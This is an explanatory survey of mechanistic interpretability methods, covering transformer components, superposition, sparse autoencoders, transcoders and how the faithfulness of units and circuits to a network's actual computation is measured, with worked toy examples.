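# Matching Interpretability Units to a Network's Own Computational Primitives

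## Neurons, attention heads, experts and learned features

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose numerical settings, called weights or parameters, come from training on data. Engineers choose the form of the operations but don't specify what the trained network does with them. The largest language models have more than a trillion weights, too many to study at once, so researchers split a network into smaller units, guess what each unit does and test the guess. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls these steps decomposition, description and validation. A bad decomposition is hard to recover from, because even a careful description won't help if the unit combines unrelated things.

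Some units, such as neurons, attention heads and experts, are built into the architecture. Others are patterns that researchers extract from the network's activations, wherever those patterns occur.

### One token's path through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Take the token "bank" in "she sat on the river bank". The network first looks up a vector for it, a list of $d$ numbers. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model that DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, described in detail, $d$ is 7,168. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (61 in that model), each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the standard design each part computes a new vector of length $d$ and adds it to the running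 total:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell}\left(a_\ell + m_\ell\right)$$

Here $x_0$ is the token's starting vector, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of attention and feed-forward layer number $\ell$. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers to read unless some layer cancels it. At the end a last matrix turns the total into logits. (The formulas here leave out biases and the rescaling step that comes before each layer.)

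Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer consists of heads that run in parallel. For the token at position $i$, a head compares a query vector $W_Q x_i$ with a key vector $W_K x_j$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

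where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A head at "bank" might put most of its weight on "river" and so copy over something about water. Programmers usually stack the results of all heads and multiply them by one big matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals letting each head add its own output to the stream independently. That is what makes a single head a candidate unit. They also split each head into a query-key part, which decides where it looks, and an output-value part, which decides what it copies.

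### Feed-forward layers: plain, gated and routed

The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. In its plain form it has two matrices with a nonlinearity between them:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 x) = \sum_k \max(0,\, w_k\cdot x)\, u_k$$

The ReLU function, $\max(0,\cdot)$, sets negative numbers to zero. Each coordinate of the hidden vector after this step is a neuron. The sum on the right has one term per neuron. In each term, $w_k$, a row of $W_1$, is the pattern that neuron $k$ responds to, and $u_k$, a column of $W_2$, is the vector it adds to the stream when active. A plain layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

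Most recent models use a gated layer instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared several versions, among them SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{SwiGLU}}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. A neuron is now the product of two numbers, one from the gate matrix and one from the up matrix. Unlike a ReLU neuron, it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Leaving out SiLU gives a bilinear layer, the product of two linear functions.

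To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to offset the third matrix. After full pre-training, log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) on held-out text was 1.677 for the ReLU network, 1.648 for the bilinear one and 1.636 for the SwiGLU one. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited the result to "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts that the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all adopted SwiGLU.

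A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the one feed-forward network with many small ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the recipe in a form that covers most of what matters here:

$$\mathrm{MoE}(x) = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{shared}} \mathrm{FFN}_i(x) + \sum_{i\,\in\,T(x)} g_i\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j\in T(x)} s_j}, \qquad s_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(e_i\cdot x)$$

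Each routed expert has a learned vector $e_i$. The router scores the token against all of these vectors, picks the set $T(x)$ of the $K$ highest-scoring experts and weights each one's output by its share $g_i$ of the total score. Shared experts run on every token. DeepSeek-V3 adds a small correction $b_i$ to each score before picking, and lowers $b_i$ for experts that have been getting too many tokens. The correction affects only which experts are picked, and the weights $g_i$ still come from the raw scores. An expert therefore sometimes runs partly because other experts had been getting too many tokens, which makes routing choices harder to interpret.

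*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) introduced the practice of splitting experts into smaller ones so that more of them can combine on each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 routed experts and one shared expert per layer, each with 3,072 neurons, and runs six routed experts plus the shared one on each token. Each layer therefore has about 1.18 million neurons, or 165 per dimension of the residual stream, but uses only 21,504 of them for any one token. In the first three layers, a fixed hash of the token's identity selects the routed experts, so context doesn't affect the choice.

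The same model also has four parallel residual streams instead of the usual one. At each attention or feed-forward step, a small set of weights controls how much to read from each stream, how much to write back to each, and how much to mix them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, measured these weights in the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that a typical step effectively uses about two of the four streams, though the dominant stream changes with depth.

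### Why neurons have axes and the residual stream does not

What a network does to a vector determines whether it makes sense to ask what each coordinate stands for.

Layers read from and write to the residual stream through matrices. One could therefore build a rotation $R$ into every matrix that writes to the stream and the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads from it. The network would behave exactly as before, but the stream would have entirely different coordinates. Nothing in the architecture favours coordinate 12 over a direction that mixes all 7,168 coordinates.

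The activations of a neuron layer cannot be rotated freely, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs $(1,-1)$. ReLU gives $(1,0)$. If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,0)$. No adjustment of the neighbouring matrices can hide this rotation. The coordinate-by-coordinate product in a gated layer also prevents free rotation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates of this kind. A privileged basis is a reason to check whether single neurons are meaningful, but it does not guarantee that they are.

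In real transformers, some residual-stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied this in a 200-million-parameter model. Rotating the trained model left its loss almost unchanged, and models trained with random rotations built in learned just as well, without the outliers in the stream. Their paper, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally attributes the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. So the outliers seem to be a side effect of training rather than something the network needs.

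### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Studying individual neurons, the obvious approach, worked up to a point in image networks, where researchers found neurons for curves and for dog heads. In language models, they mostly found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions vision neurons that fire on both poetry and dice. It also reports that, of about 307,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2, GPT-4 could write a short explanation accounting for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203, or under 2%. That share is very low, even though part of the shortfall may be due to the explainer, since a neuron can have one meaning that is hard to state briefly.

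The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If each feature is rarely active, a network can represent features with overlapping directions and only occasional interference.

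Elhage and colleagues built a small network to show that this can happen. It squeezes a list of $n$ feature values $x$ into $m<n$ dimensions and tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

When five features that are usually active must fit in two dimensions, the trained network keeps the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. When the features are sparse, the network stores additional ones in overlapping directions.

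Overlapping storage works only if features rarely interfere with each other, which is why sparsity matters. For example, five features can be stored as unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. When one feature is on at strength 1, the readout before the bias and ReLU is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 followed by the ReLU leaves only the active feature, with a value that is somewhat too small but can be corrected by using longer vectors. When two features that are two places apart are both on at strength 1, their readouts fall to 0.19 and the bias and ReLU reduce them to zero, while the feature between them, which is off, ends up at 0.31.

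Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since a network with more features than neurons must use some neurons for several features. But the two are distinct, because superposition can occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons, and neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) observes that even neurons in a randomly initialised network may be polysemantic. The toy network proves that superposition is possible, but it is much less certain how much of a large language model's computation superposition accounts for.

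### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions that are seldom active, one can try to recover them from examples. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, collected activation vectors $x$ from small language models and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a learned dictionary:

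$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx+b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{\top}c = \sum_i c_i f_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert c\rVert_1$$

The rows $f_i$ of $M$ form the dictionary, and there can be more of them than $x$ has dimensions. The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total activity of the features, which pushes most of the $c_i$ to zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the trade-off between the two terms. The rows have fixed length because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making $c$ small and $f$ long.

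To score the features, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each one from sample texts and then predict its activity on other texts from the description alone. On average, SAE features scored higher than the raw coordinates, random directions and two classical statistical decompositions, but the advantage shrank with depth and had nearly disappeared by the final layer. Scores also varied between features. Among the first five in one dictionary, the feature described as "the number '5'" (together with some personal names) scored 0.57, and the one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* gives a further reason not to rely on such scores, since a good score does not show that the feature reflects anything the network learned.

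An SAE's loss also includes the activation vector $x$ but not the weights and nonlinearity the network uses to produce $x$ or process it afterwards. Two networks that computed the same activations in different ways would therefore get the same dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues object that dictionary methods decompose the activations and leave the mechanisms undescribed. They also list practical problems. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. The features also depend on the SAE's training data. SAEs trained on chat text have a good feature for refusing harmful requests, which SAEs trained on general text tend to lack.

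### From units to explanations

An explanation needs connections as well as units. A circuit is a set of units and the connections through which they produce some behaviour. For example, features for the words of a title might feed a feature that promotes their acronym.

Researchers usually test whether a unit matters by ablation, which means switching it off or fixing it at an average value and seeing what changes. Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that was active on certain apostrophes, and the prediction that fell most was "s", as one would expect for words like "let's". The result can depend greatly on what replaces the unit. Zhao and colleagues ablated the steps that mix the four residual streams in the first half of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Removing the mixing raised perplexity by 41%, while fixing each mixing step at its average raised it by only 0.2%. Comparing the two results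 shows that the model's performance depends on the mixing but hardly on adjusting it from token to token.

A more ambitious check is to build a replacement model, in which sparse imitations stand in for some of the original layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with a kind of transcoder, a wide, sparse model that learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Their largest replacement agreed with the original on the next token for 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy cases. To study one prompt, they add the missing error back in and hold the attention weights fixed, which makes the outputs match exactly. Because this match is guaranteed by construction, it doesn't show whether the two models reach the output in the same way. They therefore perturb both models and compare the responses,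 calling the degree of agreement mechanistic faithfulness.

They also note that raw neurons could replace the transcoder features in the same procedure and still yield useful insights. Neurons are parts of the original computation, but most of them are hard to interpret. Learned directions are often easier to interpret, though it is less certain that the network computes with them. The question is whether the units of an explanation should follow the network's own operations (its neurons, attention circuits, routed experts or pieces of its weight matrices) or may be general directions in its activations.

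## What makes a unit fit a computation, and how fit is measured

The argument for matching units to the architecture is that an explanation of a network should describe how the network computes its outputs. A description built from other operations can agree with the network on all the data checked and still be wrong on other data. Units should therefore have the same functional form as the network's own operations, which makes such errors less likely.

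Whether an explanation has to describe the computation depends on what the explanation is for. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, distinguishes modelling a representation from modelling a computation. An SAE models only the representation, so its description is sound if its features are readable and add up to the right vectors. A transcoder stands in for the layer, so it can be wrong about how the layer gets from input to output. Two mechanisms that agree on ordinary text may behave differently on unusual text, which is where people most want an explanation they can trust.

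*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as one whose explanations must be causal-mechanistic, falsifiable, and about what is really in the network. Anyone who accepts this definition must therefore aim to describe the network's own computation. Someone who only wants a reliable detector for some topic can reasonably decline the definition.

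### An exact imitation that goes wrong

The claim that a description can fit the data and fail elsewhere is easy to prove with a small example. Take a layer with two neurons, $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and suppose the data consist of the points (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Here is an imitation with three units:

$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

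| Input | Layer's output | Imitation's output | Active neurons in the layer | Active units in the imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The imitation matches the layer exactly on the three data points. It is also sparser, with a mean L0 of 1 against the layer's 4/3, so a training procedure that rewards accuracy and few active units would select it over the layer's own neurons. But at (2,1) it outputs 5 where the layer outputs 3. Its gradient there is (3,1) and the layer's is (1,1), a cosine similarity of $4/(\sqrt{10}\sqrt{2})\approx 0.89$. It also fails at (0.5,0.5), halfway between two of the data points, so the errors are not confined to extreme inputs.

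The layer bends along the lines $x_1=0$ and $x_2=0$, where its neurons switch on, while the imitation bends along $x_1=x_2$ and $x_1+x_2=1$. Two functions that agree on every input must bend in the same places, so enough data would show that these two differ. Three points are too few, and any dataset leaves most of a space with several thousand dimensions empty.

### How much the shared form buys

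Like the layer's neurons, each of the imitation's units is a ReLU of a linear function, so sharing the neurons' form is not enough to make a unit fit the layer's computation.

Olah found the same failure in trained transcoders. The original layer computed absolute values, $y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$, and a ReLU transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs copies of a vector $p$, with ones in its first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder now learned a unit that responds to $p$ and outputs $p$, which Olah calls a datapoint feature, although the original layer does nothing special for $p$. The sparsity penalty favors this unit because it handles $p$ with one active unit instead of three. Such units appeared once the product of repetition and sparsity pressure was high enough.

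The shared form isn't necessary for a close match either. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replaced feed-forward layers with a sum of gated linear maps:

$$f(x)=\sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\;U_tV_t\,x$$

The gate $\phi$ determines whether transform $t$ is active, and the low-rank matrix $U_tV_t$ of an active transform acts on the whole residual stream. A transcoder looks more like an ordinary feed-forward layer. Yet in an 18-layer model, at the same L0, mixtures of these transforms matched the original layer's response to small input changes better than transcoders did. This is evidence against a strict matching rule, though it is weaker than it looks because some of the advantage may come from extra capacity. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond along at most 50 independent directions, while each transform is a matrix and can respond along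 many.

How often the imitation has to agree with the original also matters. A per-layer transcoder must produce the right vector after every layer. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which leaves them little room to differ. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained because their features can write to several later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known computation, that these transcoders can rewrite a deep chain of steps as a sum of shallow ones and still match the model's behaviour.

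The argument now supports only a narrower point, that using the network's actual parts as units avoids the errors that come from imitating the network. Researchers can still pick the wrong parts, group them badly or misdescribe what they do. Sharkey and colleagues note that work grounding interpretability in formal theories of causality has not yet produced canonical units either.

### Measures that compare outputs

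The commonest measure of an imitation is the fraction of variance unexplained. For a layer's output $y$, its average $\bar y$ and the imitation's output $\hat y$, it is

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert y-\bar y\rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect imitation and 1 for one that always outputs the average. FVU counts errors of the same size equally, whether or not later layers use the information. Researchers therefore also put the imitation into the network and measure how the network's predictions change. They report the KL divergence $\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$ between the next-token probabilities $p$ of the original network and $q$ of the modified one, or the increase in language-modelling loss.

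FVU and KL can rank methods in opposite orders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear correction on their output. The result had lower KL than transcoders but much higher FVU, so some of the variance that transcoders capture apparently hardly affects predictions. The imitation above would score 0 on both measures on its three data points.

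### Scores for graphs and circuits

An attribution graph traces one prompt through a replacement model. Its nodes include active features and error nodes, which stand for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines two scores that Ameisen and colleagues introduced. The replacement score is the share of influence, along paths from the input tokens to the output, that passes only through features. If features supply 80% of the input to the output, and error nodes supply half of the input to those features, the score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Graph completeness, which is more lenient, is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. A replacement model that reproduces the original exactly has no error nodes, so both scores are perfect however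 unfaithful its units are. The full set of original neurons also gets a replacement score of 1, without explaining anything.

For a circuit, researchers fix everything outside it at average values and see how much of the behaviour is left. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested circuits for subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the quantity $m$ is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", averaged over many such examples. With $M$ the whole model, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the model with every unit at its average,

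$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

The ideal faithfulness is 1. The ideal completeness is 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the task. This completeness is unrelated to the graph score of the same name.

Faithfulness scores can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 0.20 and 3.48 for circuits for two types of sentence that invite a wrong first reading. The second circuit's preference was more than three times as strong as the full model's, so the units left out must have been weakening that preference in the full model. Because $m$ is an average, a circuit can also score exactly 1 by overshooting on half the examples and undershooting on the rest.

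Redundant units cause a different problem. If either of two attention heads can supply an answer, removing one changes nothing, so a search that removes units one at a time discards both. A search that starts from a corrupted input and restores one head at a time finds both. But when the answer requires both heads, restoring one alone isn't enough, so only removal finds them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) therefore combines the two procedures.

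A stricter test is to ablate the supposedly unused units in any combination. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, require an interpretation to survive changes to components outside its circuit. Ablating all of these units together can miss effects that cancel. If one unit adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. With $n$ unused units there are $2^n$ combinations, so researchers either sample them or search for the worst one, and some methods for decomposing weight matrices do that search during training. A description that counts every unit as used passes trivially, so the test is informative only alongside a measure of sparsity.

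### Derivatives, repeated training and predicted edits

Jacobian alignment compares how two layers respond to tiny changes in the input. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. With an imitation's Jacobian $\hat J$, the alignment is

$$\frac{\langle J,\hat J\rangle}{\lVert J\rVert\,\lVert \hat J\rVert},\qquad\text{where for a ReLU layer}\quad J(x)=\sum_{k\ \text{active}} u_k w_k^{\top}$$

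and $\langle J,\hat J\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Olah's case for it rests on the formula on the right. The Jacobian contains the input and output weights of whichever neurons are active, but it does not change if one reorders the neurons, or doubles a neuron's input weights and halves its output weights. So it reflects the mechanism without the arbitrary parts of the parameters. In the absolute-value example, adding a penalty for mismatched Jacobians got rid of the datapoint feature.

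The cosine does not depend on the gradients' scale. At the data point (1,1), under the usual software convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0, the imitation above has gradient (2,2) and the layer has gradient (1,1). Their cosine is 1, although the imitation is twice as steep. Derivatives also describe only very small changes, so they may be of little use for predicting the effect of switching a unit off.

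Olah doesn't want a perfect match. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian should show one strong direction of response and about nine weak ones, which are clutter that an explanation could leave out. This argument depends on superposition being real, so anyone who doubts that has less reason to excuse a low score.

Another check is to train the imitation twice from different random seeds. Shabalin and Piotrowski count a transcoder feature as recurring if the other run contains a feature whose input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own. A feature that appears in only one run is a poor candidate for something in the network. A recurring feature could still be an artefact, because both runs use the same data and sparsity penalty. The rule can also be too strict. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of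 Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that individual SAE features change between runs while the subspaces they span persist.

The most demanding test of an explanation is to use it to predict the result of an edit, then make the edit. Hu and colleagues want researchers to state what operation a unit performs, then derive which later quantities should change and which should not. The imitation above attributes the output at (1,1) to a single unit, so removing that unit should reduce the output from 2 to 0. In the real layer, removing either neuron reduces it only to 1. Even a successful edit can mislead. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute over interventions that may produce the expected output by activating a normally dormant pathway.

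### Readable, important, or part of the mechanism

Interpretability papers often conflate three claims about a unit, each of which needs its own evidence: that people can tell what it responds to, that the network's output depends on it, and that the network itself uses it as a unit of computation.

Olah's datapoint feature is readable because it responds to one known input. It also matters within the transcoder, where it supplies the output for that input, but the original layer has no such unit. The same kind of mistake can occur when the units are the network's own parts. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that readable circuits, pruned from transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, differ from what those models compute.

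A unit can also affect a model's answers without holding the knowledge it appears to hold. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, had the small model Qwen3-0.6B answer two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to rephrasings and to new questions. However, replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions didn't change the preference. Their activations were nearly constant, typically varying by 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53. The model relies on a steady signal from these neurons, and Yavuz found no sign that they carry information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

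The reverse error is to infer from a small ablation effect that a unit plays no part. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss. They also warn that a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, may recover a grammatical property that the model represents but doesn't use for the task.

### When several decompositions fit

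Several explanations of the same network may all score perfectly. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. They found 85 subnetworks that each did the task perfectly when run alone. On average, there were about 536 ways to assign logic gates to a subnetwork's neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activations. In a series of such networks, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

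All of these explanations used the network's own neurons, so matching the architecture does not solve the problem. XOR has only four distinct inputs, which constrain an explanation about as poorly as the three points constrained the imitation above. Large models face far more varied inputs, but Yavuz found a milder version of the problem in them too. One riddle asks about the enemy of the hero of *The Lion King*, and copying in the activations of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" changes the answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons on each of several such riddles. In Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough to change the *Lion King* answer. Among riddles where copying all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B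 and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that researchers should stop looking for the one true decomposition of a network. Biologists describe the same organism at several levels, and the best description of a network likewise depends on whether the aim is to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions.

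The comparison with mechanics doesn't justify accepting the imitation as a description of how the layer works, because the formulations of mechanics agree on every experiment, while the imitation and the layer disagree at (2,1). Accepting several descriptions is reasonable when they agree on new inputs and on interventions, or when they answer different questions.

Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are the same if every model that implements one also implements the other. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10, built 100 transformers for each, and compared the models' internal representations. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the four algorithms based on sorting scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another and 0.01 when compared with the two based on counting. Whether sorting upwards and sorting downwards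 are the same explanation depends on the chosen level of abstraction, which Sun and Toneva treat as part of the interpretation.

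## Transcoders: imitating a feed-forward layer instead of its output

SAEs trained on either side of a feed-forward layer describe its input and output. Explaining the layer also requires knowing which input features produce which output features. This is hard to determine with ordinary SAEs because the input features affect the output features through the layer's neurons.

### Why SAE features are hard to trace through a layer

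Take a plain ReLU layer in which neuron $k$ reads along $w_k$ and writes along $u_k$. Suppose feature $j$ of the input SAE, with dictionary vector $d_j$, becomes slightly more active. Each active neuron then changes in proportion to $w_k\cdot d_j$ and writes the change along $u_k$. Feature $i$ of the output SAE reads the result with its encoder vector $e_i$. If $s_j$ and $s_i$ are the two activations, and feature $i$ is already on, the strength of the connection is

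$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial s_j}=\sum_{k\ \text{active}}(e_i\cdot u_k)(w_k\cdot d_j)$$

SAE features tend to be dense mixtures of neurons, so the sum can have thousands of terms that matter. Which terms appear also depends on the token, because each neuron has its own nonlinearity. For example, if only two neurons matter and their terms are +1 and −1, the connection has strength 1 on tokens where only the positive neuron is active, −1 where only the negative neuron is active, and 0 where both are active.

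A connection measured on one input may therefore not hold on another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one input. We can't tell from that input alone whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many inputs gives a general answer, but it doesn't show how much the connection matters on any particular input.

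### A wide, sparse stand-in for the layer

A transcoder replaces the layer's neurons with a larger set of units, of which only a few are active at a time. Other researchers had proposed the idea before, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to explore it in detail. Their version is

$$z(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

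$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert \mathrm{FFN}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z(x)\rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the layer's input. The only difference from an SAE's loss is the target. An SAE has to return the vector it was given, and a transcoder has to compute the layer's output from the layer's input. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the feature's encoder vector, which sets how active the feature is, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output. They play the same roles as $w_k$ and $u_k$ do for a neuron.

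Transcoders are usually much wider than the layers they imitate. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each for the Qwen-3 models.

Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another is easy to write down. Feature $i$ adds its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, and feature $j$ in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector. The contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

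$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}}\times\underbrace{\left(f^{\,i}_{\text{dec}}\cdot f^{\,j}_{\text{enc}}\right)}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

For a worked example, take a stream with three dimensions. Feature A has the decoder vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), and feature B has (0, 1, 0). Feature C, in a later layer, has the encoder vector (0.5, −1, 1) and a bias of −0.7. The edge from A to C has the fixed strength 0.6 × 0.5 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1, and the edge from B to C has strength −1. If nothing else contributes, two tokens might look like this:

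| Source | Fixed strength | Activation on token 1 | Contribution on token 1 | Activation on token 2 | Contribution on token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.20 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| B | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.5 | −0.50 |
| C's bias | | | −0.70 | | −0.70 |
| Total | | | 1.00 (C is on) | | −0.76 (C is off) |

The strength of 1.1 is the same on both tokens, and only A's activation changes. The ReLU that determines whether C fires is still nonlinear, but that is one nonlinearity per feature instead of thousands per connection.

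The fixed product covers only the direct path along the residual stream, and the rescaling step before the later layer multiplies it by a number that varies with the token. Two features can have a large product without ever occurring in the same text. When a path runs through an attention head, the contribution includes the head's output-value matrix and its attention weight. Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention weights as given, and explaining them requires other tools, such as transcoders for queries and keys.

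### Guessing what a feature does from its connections

To trace a circuit, one starts from a feature of interest, finds the earlier features that contribute most to it on some input, and repeats this for each of them. In the first layer, the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with every token's starting vector shows which tokens activate the feature directly. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "zyk", which are endings of mostly Polish surnames.

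Dunefsky and colleagues tested the procedure by trying to work out what a feature responds to without reading any text that activates it. One such feature was in the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. Contributions from the current token came through features for semicolons, while those from earlier tokens came through features for a year, a surname and an opening parenthesis. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in academic citations, and the texts that activated it most strongly did contain them. This is better evidence than a plausible explanation devised after reading the texts, because the texts could have contradicted the guess.

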